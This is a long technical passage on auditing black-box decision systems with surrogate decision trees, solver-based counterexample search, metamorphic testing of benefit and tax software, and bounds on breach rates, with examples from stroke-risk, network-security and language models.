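All but three of the 412 were steps. Two of the four kinds of model produce predictions in steps by design, and Astra listed an average of 19.0 and 22.5 problems per run for those two, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results, so the finding that most failed reports described something real but trivial is weaker evidence than the planned check. The 164 reports not found in the model, 15% of those checked, are more worrying because they may hold only for a particular patient that Astra made up, or not at all.

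A regulator could not have used the number of problems Astra reported to pick out the flawed models. Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models.

A correct description of a model can also be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that did not match established knowledge. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Much of what Astra had read correctly from the models was noise the models had learned.

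### What carries over to trees

Astra's surrogates were formulas with a median of 128 terms. An analyst's formula with 42 terms reached a mean R² of 0.959, only 0.017 lower than Astra's. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance. A small tree would probably have matched these models less closely, because two of the four kinds of model mostly add up the effects of separate inputs, and a tree needs many leaves to approximate a sum.

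The success rate is weak evidence of how well anyone could find flaws by reading a surrogate, whether a formula or a tree. It is better evidence for querying the system itself. Astra's formulas could contain only straight lines, bends and products of two inputs, so at best they could approximate a sudden step with a steep ramp. Astra still found all eight planted steps, but it reported problems in a separate list and could send more queries to check possible problems.

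A decision tree can show jumps that the system doesn't have. If a system's risk score rises smoothly with age, the tree still has to split at particular ages, and each split looks like a jump in the score. An auditor who sees a split at 68 should query the system with otherwise identical patients aged 67 and 69 before reporting a jump.

Liu and Yang (2026) ran the one direct test of a tree in *Computation, not weight access*, using a small neural network trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take patients home to die. The network learned to underestimate that group's risk by 1.60 in log-odds.

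They then tried to find the group with a script that used only the network's predictions. The script fitted an additive model to the predictions, then searched for people on whom that model was wrong. A regression tree with up to three questions per path missed the group and instead picked out patients with extreme values of a laboratory measurement. A search through every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions, with an optional age limit, found the group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70. Astra, also using only queries, found the exact group in all three runs.

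The tree probably failed because it was grown greedily. After an additive fit, the average error is zero for women and for men, and zero for farmers and for everyone else. A first question about sex or occupation therefore does not reduce the error, as with the office in "Growing the tree" that grants a claim when exactly one of two conditions holds. A tree fitted directly to the predictions would avoid this problem, but its first questions would then be about the strongest risk factors. This test used one tree on one network, so it shows that such a miss can happen but doesn't tell us how often.

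### Shortcuts in network-security models

Jacobs and colleagues applied TRUSTEE to published models that classify network traffic. They had no known right answer to check the trees against, but they could test some of the trees' suggestions on the models themselves.

One model was a neural network that distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. The extracted tree matched it almost perfectly with only three questions. The first was about byte 49, which in the non-VPN recordings was part of the sender's hardware address. The network had apparently learned to recognise the computers used to make the recordings, which would be useless anywhere else.

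Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the tree so that VPN traffic resembled other traffic. If the tree had been a full account of the network, the network would have misclassified all the VPN traffic. Its performance did not change at all:

| Bytes changed | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

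The network had several interchangeable shortcuts, and the tree could predict its answers using only some of them. The tree therefore showed the type of fault but not its full extent. If a developer had removed only the three bytes, the network would have remained just as unreliable.

The trees also pointed to faults in other models. One was a random forest that detects 13 kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into returning more data than it should. The forest identified Heartbleed simply by the size of the server's largest reply, so an attacker who asked for less data might well escape detection. Another system, which scores how unusual traffic is, relied mainly on the number of packets. In the recording used to test it, the attack sent about six times as many packets per second as ordinary traffic.

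The tree for a third attack detector, nPrintML, suggested that the detector recognised port scans, in which an attacker looks for open entry points, by the absence of a second packet. Most scans in the original data had only one packet. Jacobs and colleagues tested the detector on traffic from a university campus, where most scans had two. It found only 14% of the scans there and none of the attempts to overload a server. The labels came from another detection program and may contain errors, but these are unlikely to explain so large a failure.

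Only people with the right background knowledge could recognise these faults, as with the surnames in the St George's admissions program. For example, the tree does not label byte 49 as part of a hardware address.

### Gender stereotypes in language models

Ozaki and colleagues could check their results another way, against rules that Blum and colleagues (2023) had already extracted from the same four language models by a different method. The models, two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, chose "he" or "she" in sentences covering eight occupations (described in "Growing the tree"). Both methods found that the models associated occupations with a gender.

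In the trees, occupation mattered more than birth period or region. Half of the most frequent rules predicted "she" from "nurse". Rules that predicted "he" from "industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" made up 18%, 16% and 12%. A tree with three questions was enough to show the pattern.

The trees did not show how strong each association was. A model that gives "she" a slightly higher probability than "he" and one that gives "he" almost no probability would both output "she". The sentences also mentioned only three facts about each person, so the trees could not reveal a bias involving anything else.

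### How large and how simple the faults were

The planted stroke flaws offer the best evidence on size, because Liu and Yang published how many patients each one affected and by how much. These are five of them:

| Planted flaw | Patients affected | Average change in log-odds | Runs in which Astra found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk drops above age 68 | 66% | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Irregular heartbeat treated as protective | 24% | 0.63 | 3 of 3 |
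| Visuospatial disorder treated as protective | 18% | 0.58 | 0 of 3 |
| Risk too low after aspirin with visible brain damage on a scan | 6% | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Unconsciousness treated as protective | 1% | 3.85 | 3 of 3 |

A fault that depends on a single input can be easy to find even if it is rare among real patients. Only 1% of patients were unconscious, but an auditor who changes one input at a time will immediately find the reversal for those patients. An auditor who has only logged decisions would have much less evidence of it.

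Astra missed only the weakest reversal, which concerned visuospatial disorder, or difficulty judging where things are. By the measure in the table, this reversal was only slightly weaker than the one for irregular heartbeat, so its size may not fully explain the miss. A small protective effect of one symptom among many may not look wrong. The script caught the reversal because its list of risk factors included that symptom.

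In these studies, surrogates and their users did well with faults that involve one input or a few common conditions, such as a wrong weight, a cut-off, an occupation or a telltale byte. They did worse when a fault appeared only if several conditions were met together, as with the women farmers, or when one shortcut hid others. None of the studies planted a fault like the benefit office's hidden rule, which combines four conditions and affects 0.2% of applicants. The smallest group defined by a combination of conditions was the 4% in the simulation, and the only tree tested on it failed.

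In the two planted-flaw studies, the auditor also knew what kinds of problem to look for. Jacobs and colleagues had no such help, so their study was more like a real audit. But they suspected a fault in all seven models they examined and included none known to be sound, so the study can't show how often a tree would raise a false alarm.

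## Using the tree to search for breaches of a specification

The faults in the last section could be found only by someone who had planted them or had the background knowledge to recognise them. If an auditor has a specification, a program can recognise faults instead. The program can search a surrogate tree for inputs that seem to violate the specification, then try them on the real system. Or the auditor can test the system first and fit a tree to the results, so that the tree describes where the system fails.

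### Turning a law into something a program can check

The benefit law is almost in the right form already. For an applicant $x$ and the office's answer $f(x)$, half of it reads

$$\text{income}\le 2{,}000 \;\wedge\; \text{savings}\le 10{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=\text{grant},$$

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". The other half requires a refusal for everyone else.

Checking a system against a real rulebook takes far more work. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) audited "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania website that advises households on their eligibility for five benefits. They first translated the eligibility rules into their own program. The manual for food assistance alone has 32 chapters. They then used a script to enter test households into the website and looked for answers that conflicted with their program's. In *Metamorphic Debugging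 for Accountable Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi (2024) report that the website told every test household it was ineligible for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. The method counts every conflict as the website's error, so it depends on the auditors having read the manuals correctly.

Sometimes working out the right answer takes a great deal of expert effort, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem. An auditor can avoid it by checking a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs must compare. For example, an applicant with a lower income must not fare worse than an otherwise identical applicant with a higher one. The auditor can check this without knowing what either applicant should get.

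In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) distinguish this weak form, which compares only people who are "otherwise identical", from a strong form in which everything else may differ too. The benefit law itself violates the strong form, because someone with an income of 1,500 and savings of 50,000 gets no benefit, while someone with an income of 1,900 and savings of 4,000 does.

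A faulty system can also satisfy a sensible relation for every input. The office's software never treats anyone worse for having a lower income, because it refuses recent movers under 25 whatever they earn. The hidden rule shows up when the auditor tests a different relation, that two applicants who differ only in whether they recently moved must get the same answer.

### Searching a tree with a solver

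A sample of 1,000 answers contains 499,500 pairs of people, but hardly any of those pairs will differ in just one feature. A surrogate tree predicts an answer for every possible person, so a program can search all possible pairs at once. Sharma and Wehrheim call their version of this idea verification-based testing.

Their example is a system that grants loans. The requirement is that a longer employment contract must not lead to a smaller loan. Suppose the surrogate tree has four leaves, with income in thousands of dollars:

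- Contract under 10, income under 30: no loan.
- Contract under 10, income at least 30: high loan.
- Contract at least 10, income under 50: medium loan.
- Contract at least 10, income at least 50: high loan.

The program writes each leaf as a logical formula. Let $c$ be the contract, $i$ the income and $L$ the loan, with 0 for none, 1 for medium and 2 for high. The program makes a second copy of the formulas for another person, marked with a dash, and adds the opposite of the requirement:

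$$\begin{aligned}
&(c<10 \wedge i<30)\Rightarrow L=0\\
&(c<10 \wedge i\ge 30)\Rightarrow L=2\\
&(c\ge 10 \wedge i<50)\Rightarrow L=1\\
&(c\ge 10 \wedge i\ge 50)\Rightarrow L=2\\
&\text{the same four lines for } c',\, i',\, L'\\
&c\le c' \;\wedge\; i=i' \;\wedge\; L>L'
\end{aligned}$$

It then passes everything to a solver, a program that either finds values that make all the formulas true or proves that none exist. Here the solver finds two people with an income of 30. The one with a contract of 9 gets a high loan and the one with a contract of 10 gets a medium loan. This pair is only a candidate counterexample, because the real system may treat the two people differently from the tree. The full procedure is a loop:

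1. Query the system on a random sample of inputs and fit a tree to the answers.
2. Have the solver find a candidate counterexample.
3. Generate more candidates, either by forbidding values the solver has already used (so that it moves from a contract of 9 to 8, then 7) or by reversing conditions on the path so that it tries other leaves.
4. Query the real system on all the candidates, and stop if one is a breach.
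5. Otherwise, add the answers that the tree got wrong to the sample, refit the tree and return to step 2.

Sharma and Wehrheim tried this on 90 models, which they made by training nine learning algorithms on ten datasets. They compared it with two ways of generating random pairs. Property-based testing draws pairs that meet the requirement's conditions, and adaptive random testing also tries to keep each new pair far from the earlier ones. All three methods had a limit of about 1,000 pairs. The table shows the number of models in which each method found a breach:

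| Models | Tree and solver | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from ordinary algorithms | 66 | 58 | 42 |
| 10 from LightGBM, set to respect the requirement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |

The LightGBM result is the most impressive because those models have very few bad pairs and random search found none of them. The tree method was also faster on every model. Every reported breach is real because the program confirmed it on the model itself.

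The method also found no breach in nine models where a random method found one. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and the tree seems to have generalised from the data differently than the models did. For 7 of the 90 models, the first tree already met the requirement, so the program stopped without trying any pairs.

### Other requirements and other surrogates

In *MLCHECK*, Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) extended the method from this one kind of requirement to any that the auditor can write as an assumption about inputs and an assertion about answers. For fairness, the assumption is that two people differ only in gender, and the assertion is that they get the same answer. With three other features $a$, $b$ and $d$, the solver looks for

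$$a=a' \wedge b=b' \wedge d=d' \wedge \text{gender}\ne\text{gender}' \wedge \text{answer}\ne\text{answer}'.$$

A requirement can also concern a single input. For example, a system that labels something a dog must also label it an animal. The auditor can limit the values so that the solver doesn't generate a 150-year-old person. The surrogate can be a decision tree or a small neural network.

For fairness, Sharma and colleagues compared MLCheck with SG and Aequitas, two specialised tools, on six kinds of model and two datasets. These are the average numbers of unfair pairs in half of the tests:

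| Model and data | MLCheck, tree | MLCheck, network | SG | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income | 102.3 | 65.2 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| Decision tree, income | 214.0 | 64.3 | 225.5 | 112.0 |
| Naive Bayes, credit | 3.0 | 39.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Random forest, credit | 154.6 | 69.4 | 251.4 | 10.2 |
| First fairness-aware model, credit | 0 | 19.9 | could not run | could not run |
| Second fairness-aware model, credit | 120.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

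In the 12 tests, the tree version of MLCheck found the most unfair pairs six times, the network version four times and SG twice. On each of the two fairness-aware models, which are meant to avoid such pairs, one version of MLCheck found many and the other found few or none, so an auditor gains by trying both surrogates. The counts measure how well a tool finds unfair pairs, not how unfair a model is to real people.

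The tree surrogate did badly on images. Sharma and colleagues trained networks to give a fixed answer whenever a small pattern appeared in the corner of a 100-pixel image, then searched for images with the pattern that got a different answer. When they had added 10,000 such images to the training data, the search found a breach in every run of all 16 tests with the network surrogate, and in no run with the tree surrogate. A tree that checks one pixel at a time probably approximates a network that combines 100 pixels poorly.

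### When the first tree equals the law

Now suppose the auditor's first tree for the benefit office is the legal tree. The auditor asks the solver for a qualified applicant whom the tree refuses, and none exists. Asking for two people who differ only in a recent move doesn't help, because the tree has no question about moves and gives both the same answer. Sharma and Wehrheim's program would stop here without having found a breach. (The next section covers what an unsuccessful search proves.)

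The auditor could easily end up in this position. A first sample of 1,000 inputs drawn evenly from the wide ranges in "Choosing the inputs and checking the answers" has a 61% chance of containing no wrongful refusal. The tree's thresholds will probably be a little off at first, with an income limit of 1,700, say, instead of 2,000. The solver then proposes someone with an income of 1,900, the office pays, and the correction moves the threshold closer to 2,000. The loop keeps improving the tree until it matches the law and the solver has no more cases to propose.

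These corrections can still reveal the hidden rule if the auditor varies the fields that the tree doesn't use. The tree uses only income and savings, so the solver's candidates leave all other fields open. If the auditor fills in ages evenly from 18 to 87 and makes half the people recent movers, each qualified candidate has a 5% chance of being a recent mover under 25. After 59 such candidates, the auditor has a 95% chance of having found a wrongful refusal. If the auditor always fills in a 40-year-old who hasn't moved, that chance stays at zero.

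When the specification gives the right answer for every input, as the benefit law does, the auditor should also check each answer as it arrives, including those collected to fit the tree. A wrongful refusal found this way also restarts the loop. A tree fitted to a sample with one such refusal may predict refusal from a high house number. The solver then proposes other qualified people with high house numbers, the office pays most of them, and these answers remove the false rule from the tree.

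### Systems that remember earlier inputs

Suppose the office's website refused a corrected claim whenever it had refused the applicant's previous one. Two identical forms could then get different answers, and a tree fitted to individual forms couldn't account for the difference.

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced black-box checking, a method for such systems, in 1999. Rahman and Eisty (2025) describe it in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a review of testing methods that learn a model of the system. The auditor learns a state machine instead of a tree. A state machine is a diagram of the conditions the system can be in and how each input moves it from one to another. A program called a model checker searches this machine for a sequence of inputs that violates the requirement, and the auditor tries the sequence on the real system. If the system behaves differently from the machine, the auditor uses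 the sequence to correct the machine.

Black-box checking follows the same loop as with a tree, except when the search finds nothing. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, explain that it then looks for any input sequence on which the machine and the system disagree, usually by random testing. Verification-based testing lacks this step, and adding it would help in auditing the benefit office. If the solver found nothing, the auditor would keep querying until an answer differed from the legal tree's.

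If the auditor knows that the system has at most $n$ states, a systematic test can replace the random one, and the procedure then ends with a definite verdict. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes this version. The systematic test takes time that grows like $p^{\,n-l+1}$, where $p$ is the number of possible inputs at each step and $l$ is the number of states in the learned machine. With ten possible inputs and a learned machine that has five fewer states than the bound, this expression equals a million.

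The limit on states also helps the auditor check that something doesn't go on forever, such as a claim staying pending. The auditor repeats the suspicious cycle of inputs $n+1$ times. By then, a system with $n$ states must have started the cycle twice from the same state, so the same behaviour can continue forever.

Shijubo and colleagues extended the method to systems whose behaviour is partly random. Their program estimates the probability of each change of state and finds the inputs most likely to lead to a given outcome, such as a communication error. It then tests whether the real system produces that outcome as often as predicted.

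### Fitting a tree to passes and failures

An auditor who has already found failures can use a tree to describe them. Each test becomes one record, labelled "pass" or "fail", and the learning program looks for questions that separate the two. The resulting tree shows the circumstances in which the system breaks the specification, rather than how the system decides.

In the benefit office example, a surrogate fitted to the office's answers starts with income and savings, and the hidden rule comes last, if it appears at all. A tree fitted to the test results starts with the two questions that reveal the fault, which are whether the person moved recently and then their age. A test fails only when all four conditions of the hidden rule hold, and a greedy program splits first on the condition that the fewest people meet (see "Reading the tree"), which here is the recent move.

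The tree can still miss failures when they are rare. Only 0.2% of applicants fail, so the question about moves lowers impurity by just 0.00009, and a minimum-gain setting could easily block it. If the auditor weights the failures to count as much in total as the passes, the gain rises to 0.43. But the weighted tree then makes it look as if almost everyone in the leaf for recent movers under 25 is wrongly refused, when only a quarter are, so the auditor should report the unweighted share.

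Without weights, the same leaf would predict "pass", since three quarters of its members pass. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) therefore argues that accuracy, precision and recall are poor measures of a tree meant to explain failures. It instead averages the leaves' failure rates, weighting each leaf by its share of all failures. At the benefit office, a tree that splits only on moves and age would score 25%, compared with an overall failure rate of 0.2%.

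Not every failure is the system's fault. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) tested an aircraft autopilot that was supposed to reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. One rule they extracted was that the autopilot fails if the pilot points the nose down and keeps the throttle low. The aircraft's handbook requires the opposite for a climb, so these failures don't show a fault in the autopilot. Their rules predicted passes and failures with an average accuracy of 83%, but only someone who knew the subject could tell which failures mattered.

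### Sixteen rules for tax software

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) applied the whole approach to US income tax in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*. They tested the versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free program, for the tax years 2018 to 2021. Errors in such programs can be costly for users, because US tax courts don't accept misuse of tax software as a defence against penalties.

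They worked with legal and tax experts to draw 16 relations from Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publications. Two concern age and blindness, four the earned income tax credit for lower-paid workers, two the child tax credit, four the education credit and four itemised deductions. Most compare two taxpayers. For example, a blind person must get at least as good a result as an otherwise identical sighted person. Relations 8 and 12 compare four people because they concern how the effect of a credit changes with income.

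Relation 3 says that in 2020, a married person who filed separately could not receive the earned income credit. If $x$ and $y$ are two such people who differ only in the credit they claim, the relation is

$$\text{claim}(x)>0 \;\wedge\; \text{claim}(y)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; F(x)=F(y),$$

where $F$ is the tax return that the program calculates, meaning the refund, or a negative amount if the person owes tax. A claim by someone who isn't entitled to the credit must make no difference.

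The relations had to follow changes in the law. The income limit in relation 4, for couples filing jointly, rose from $54,884 in 2018 to $57,414 in 2021. In 2021 people filing separately became eligible for the credit, so relation 3 changed too.

The tool TenForty generates a fictional taxpayer, changes the relevant fields to create a second one, and runs both through the software. If the results violate the relation by more than a dollar, the pair fails. The tool then generates new pairs near those with the largest violations. In 15 minutes per relation, it produced between 14,636 and 37,634 test cases on average.

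The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. The 2020 version failed seven relations and the 2021 version six:

| Relation | Failed tests, 2020 | Failed tests, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Filing separately: claiming the earned income credit changes nothing | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 (under the new law) |
| 4. Filing jointly above the income limit: claiming it changes nothing | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
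| 9. Filing separately: claiming the education credit changes nothing | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
| 10. Filing jointly with $180,000 or more: claiming it changes nothing | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
| 11. Filing jointly with up to $160,000: a larger education credit never lowers the return | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| 13. Medical expenses of up to 7.5% of income change nothing | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
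| 16. Itemised deductions above the standard deduction never lower the return | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

(The study's overview swaps relations 3 and 4 for 2021, but its results table lists them as they are here.) The software began to comply with relation 3 in 2021 because the law changed, not because the software was corrected. The failure shares don't measure how many real taxpayers were affected, because the tool invented the taxpayers and searched near earlier failures. In relations 3, 4, 9 and 10, the invented taxpayer also enters a credit they are not entitled to, so these failures mean that the software doesn't stop a wrong claim.

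Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues merged each pair into one record, with separate columns for each person's details, such as income, and fitted a CART tree to the passes and failures. Relation 4 needed no tree because every test failed. For relation 3, the tree isolated the minority of tests that passed, which had an income below $16,720 and a calculated tax return below $80. The software failed to enforce the relation for nearly everyone else. The researchers suggested, but didn't confirm, that other credits for people with very low returns might explain the exceptions. A tester can't set the tax return directly to check the tree's rule, because the software calculates it.

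In the tree for relation 9, the tests passed only when the tax return was zero, which the researchers attributed to rounding. In the tree for relation 13, the failures were among people who itemised their deductions and had medical expenses above $13,487. The researchers suspected a new option in the 2020 version that let users choose between itemised and standard deductions. High medical expenses could also be a proxy for high income, because relation 13 covers only expenses of up to 7.5% of income, so everyone in that leaf had an income of at least about $179,800.

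Fitting trees to records of which lines of code had run also pointed to particular loops and conditions in the program. An outside auditor couldn't do this, but a developer could use the method to find the error.

Relation 4 seems to have failed because the software doesn't properly check income for this credit, as the study suggests. In one place, the study also suggests that the developers had not updated the income limit, but that can't explain the failures. The limit rose every year, so an outdated one would be lower and would still exclude everyone above the new one.

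Relation 5 requires that someone who qualifies for the earned income credit get at least as much as a similar person who doesn't. The 2020 version passed all 36,450 tests of this relation even though it accepted claims from people above the income limit, because a program that gives the credit to both people still meets the requirement.

### Stronger relations and better questions

The 2024 follow-up by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues discusses a weakness of trees in this work. Many tax rules compare two amounts, such as medical expenses with 7.5% of income. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that boundary with a staircase: expenses up to 1,500 if income is about 20,000, up to 4,500 if it is about 60,000, and so on. The result is large and hard to read. They propose trees whose questions can combine several features. A simpler remedy, when the auditor knows the law,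 is to add the ratio of expenses to income as another column. (The follow-up also gives the income threshold for relation 3 as $167,000, where the original study has $16,720.)

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) addresses relations that are too weak to catch some errors. In its example, a single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on income between $11,600 and $47,150, so someone with $20,000 owes $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything would calculate $2,400, yet it satisfies the relation that a higher income never means less tax.

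They solve this by comparing rates of change. Under the correct rules, the tax rises by 10% of the added income when income goes from $5,000 to $10,000, and by 12% of it when income goes from $20,000 to $30,000. The faulty program uses 12% both times, so a relation that requires the rate to rise at $11,600 detects the fault. But the formula they print would miss it, because the formula requires the two rates to differ by less than 0.12, and in the faulty program they are equal.

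Writing such relations by hand is slow. *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (2023) studied whether language models could translate IRS text into formal relations, and Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues had one agent write tax software while another drafted relations to test it. With small models such as GPT-4o mini, their system passed 45% of tests in the worst case, compared with 9% to 15% for larger models working alone. These pass rates are for the tax software and don't measure how often a drafted relation states the law correctly. A tax expert would still need to read each drafted relation before an auditor used it, since a wrong relation can make a correct answer look like a breach.

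## What it proves when the tree meets the specification

Finding a breach on the real system is much stronger evidence that the system violates the specification than finding none is that it complies.

A breach proves that the system doesn't conform to the specification, even if the tree that led to it is poor. Suppose a bad tree for the benefit office predicts refusal for everybody with a house number above 400. The solver produces the case of a qualified 23-year-old who moved last month and lives at number 412, and the office refuses the claim. The tree was wrong about the reason, but the office itself refused a claim that the law required it to grant.

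If the search finds no violation, the solver may have proved that the tree treats every possible applicant lawfully. That proof applies to the office's software only as far as the software and the tree agree.

### A bound on the system's breaches

Take a requirement on single inputs, a system $f$ and a tree $T$. Wherever the system breaches the requirement, the tree either gives the same answer, and so breaches it too, or gives a different answer. Under any one input distribution, therefore,

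$$\Pr[f\text{ breaches at }x]\;\le\;\Pr[T\text{ breaches at }x]+\Pr[T(x)\ne f(x)].$$

The legal tree never breaches the law and disagrees with the office's software on 0.2% of real applicants. The limit on the software's breach rate is therefore 0 + 0.2% = 0.2%, which is exactly the true rate, because the disagreements are the wrongful refusals. An auditor could correctly report that the software follows the law for at least 99.8% of applicants. But the software wrongly refuses the other 0.2%, who make up every qualified applicant under 25 who recently moved.

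In practice the auditor knows only an upper limit on the disagreement rate. If that limit is 0.39%, as in the example in "Measuring how faithful the tree is", the office could still be making up to 390 wrongful decisions per 100,000 applicants.

By the same reasoning, the system's breach rate is at least the tree's breach rate minus the rate at which the two disagree. Suppose a tree predicts unlawful refusals for 0.2% of applicants, and a fidelity test shows that the tree and the office disagree on at most 0.1%. Then the office must be unlawfully refusing at least 0.1% of applicants, even if the auditor has not yet seen a case. A simpler way to check is to send the office one of the predicted cases.

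### Requirements on pairs and groups

When a requirement compares two inputs, the tree can miss the system's breach by being wrong about either of them, so disagreement counts twice:

$$\Pr[f\text{ breaches on }(x,x')]\;\le\;\Pr[T\text{ breaches on }(x,x')]+\Pr[T(x)\ne f(x)]+\Pr[T(x')\ne f(x')].$$

The auditor has to measure the disagreement rate separately for each member of the pair, on inputs distributed like that member. This is easy to overlook because the second person is usually invented. Suppose the requirement is that a recent move makes no difference, and let $x$ be a real applicant and $x'$ the same person with the answer about moving reversed. The legal tree treats both alike, so it has no breaches. An auditor who doubled the 0.2% measured on real applicants would conclude that at most 0.4% of pairs are breaches, but the disagreement rate may be higher on the altered applicants.

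The true share is 2.5%, because the software's answer changes for every qualified applicant under 25. Among real applicants, 92% have not moved, so 92% of their invented partners have moved. The legal tree gives the wrong answer for 2.3% of all invented partners, so the correct limit is 0.2% + 2.3% = 2.5%.

A requirement that compares groups needs a different calculation. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) analyzes the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a copy disagrees with the system on a share $d$ of all people, and the smaller group makes up a share $p$ of them, the paper's result implies that the difference calculated from the copy is wrong by at most $d/p$. For applicants under 25, who are 10% of the total, the limit is 0.2%/10%, or 2 percentage points. The legal tree shows no difference between the age groups, while the software pays 23% of applicants under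 25 and 25% of the rest, so the error is as large as the limit allows. For recent movers under 25, the limit is 25 points, and the office pays none of them.

### Every input, small groups and the next version

These bounds apply to averages over a distribution, so they cannot show that a system never breaches its specification. The system could breach it even if the disagreement rate is 0.0001% or a random test finds no disagreement.

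If a group makes up a share $g$ of all inputs, an overall limit of ε on the breach rate allows a rate of up to ε/g within the group. When $g$ is ε or less, every input in the group could be a breach. Suppose the auditor wants to show that the office refuses at most 1% of qualified recent movers under 25. This group makes up 0.2% of applicants, so the overall limit would have to be 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 random queries without a disagreement to establish. An auditor who thinks to test the group directly can establish the 1% limit with about 300 queries inside it. In this case, the first of those queries would expose the fault.

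The evidence also goes out of date. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes trust in a surrogate as "perishable" and says that retraining or a change in the inputs voids it. A change in the inputs is easier to miss. If the share of recent movers among applicants doubled to 16%, wrongful refusals would double to 0.4%, even though neither the software nor the tree had changed.

An owner can also change the system on purpose after the audit. In an example by Yan and Zhang, the auditor queries a random half of the people in a group and estimates the group's approval rate accurately. The owner then switches to a model that gives the same answers for that half and different ones for the rest. The difference in approval rates between groups can change by as much as 50 percentage points, even though every answer in the auditor's records is still correct.

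Their remedy is to choose queries so that all models of the permitted type that fit the answers have nearly the same difference in approval rates. The auditor must know what type of model the company uses and assume the company will keep using it. If that type is flexible enough to fit any answers, the result by Godinot and colleagues applies, and no choice of queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling.

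An auditor could instead require every new version to repeat the old answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* points out that this can be far too strict. Reconstructing a model from its answers takes many queries, so an owner who had to preserve all those answers could be unable to make harmless improvements.

### Weekly trees as compliance documents

There is still a good case for using trees in compliance work. A bank has to account for its systems to people who will never query them, and those people can read a set of if-then rules. The bank can date the rules, archive them and compare them with last week's. A compliance officer can spot an odd rule and ask about it, which is hard to do with a file of weights.

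*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) proposes this use for a system that detects card fraud. The bank would fit a tree to the system's outputs every week and put the rules into its audit documentation and reports to regulators. Other methods would explain single decisions, such as a blocked payment that a customer disputes. The system is a representative example rather than a particular bank's, and it handles 4.2 million payments a day, of which about 0.08% are fraudulent.

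Mestre and colleagues compared five explanation techniques and gave rule extraction the highest compliance score, 5 out of 5. Their formula is

$$\text{compliance}=0.6\times\text{auditability}+0.4\times\text{traceability}.$$

The compliance score does not include fidelity, so a tree that described the fraud system badly would score the same as a perfect copy. They did rate the fidelity of rule extraction at 4 out of 5, but they based that rating on the literature and their own judgement, without fitting a tree and measuring it. The rating counts only towards a separate score for usefulness to developers.

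The system catches 83% of frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent, so it flags about 3,930 payments a day. A tree that approved everything would match it on 99.9% of payments. Suppose the specification forbids flagging a payment only because the customer is abroad, and a weekly tree with 99.9% fidelity meets this requirement. The tree and the system disagree on the remaining 0.1%, which is 4,200 payments a day and more than the system flags in total. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that every flag is a breach.

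The bank can do much better than this, because it has the system's answer to every payment. It can count the week's disagreements exactly, and count them separately for flagged payments. If there were 1,000 disagreements, and the tree had no breaches on that week's payments, the system could have had at most 1,000 breaches. Reported with that figure, the tree would be a useful document for that week. It might not describe the next week, since fraudsters change their methods in response to detection, which Mestre and colleagues acknowledge as a problem for surrogates.

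### Testing the requirement directly

An auditor can put an upper limit on the breach rate without a tree, by drawing random applicants, sending their details to the office and comparing each answer with the law. If none of $n$ answers breaches the law, the limit at 95% confidence is about $3/n$, the same as for disagreements in a fidelity test.

The next table gives both methods 3,000 queries and assumes that neither the system nor the tree ever breaches the requirement. With the tree, half the queries go into growing it and half into testing its fidelity:

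| Situation | Limit from direct testing | Limit from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs; tree and system agree on every test | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Pairs; tree and system agree on every test | 0.20% | 0.98% |
| Single inputs; tree and system disagree on 60 of 1,500 tests | 0.10% | 4.9% |

Direct testing of pairs takes two queries per pair. The tree does worse there because the auditor must measure fidelity on two distributions, using 750 queries for each, and split the permitted risk of error between them.

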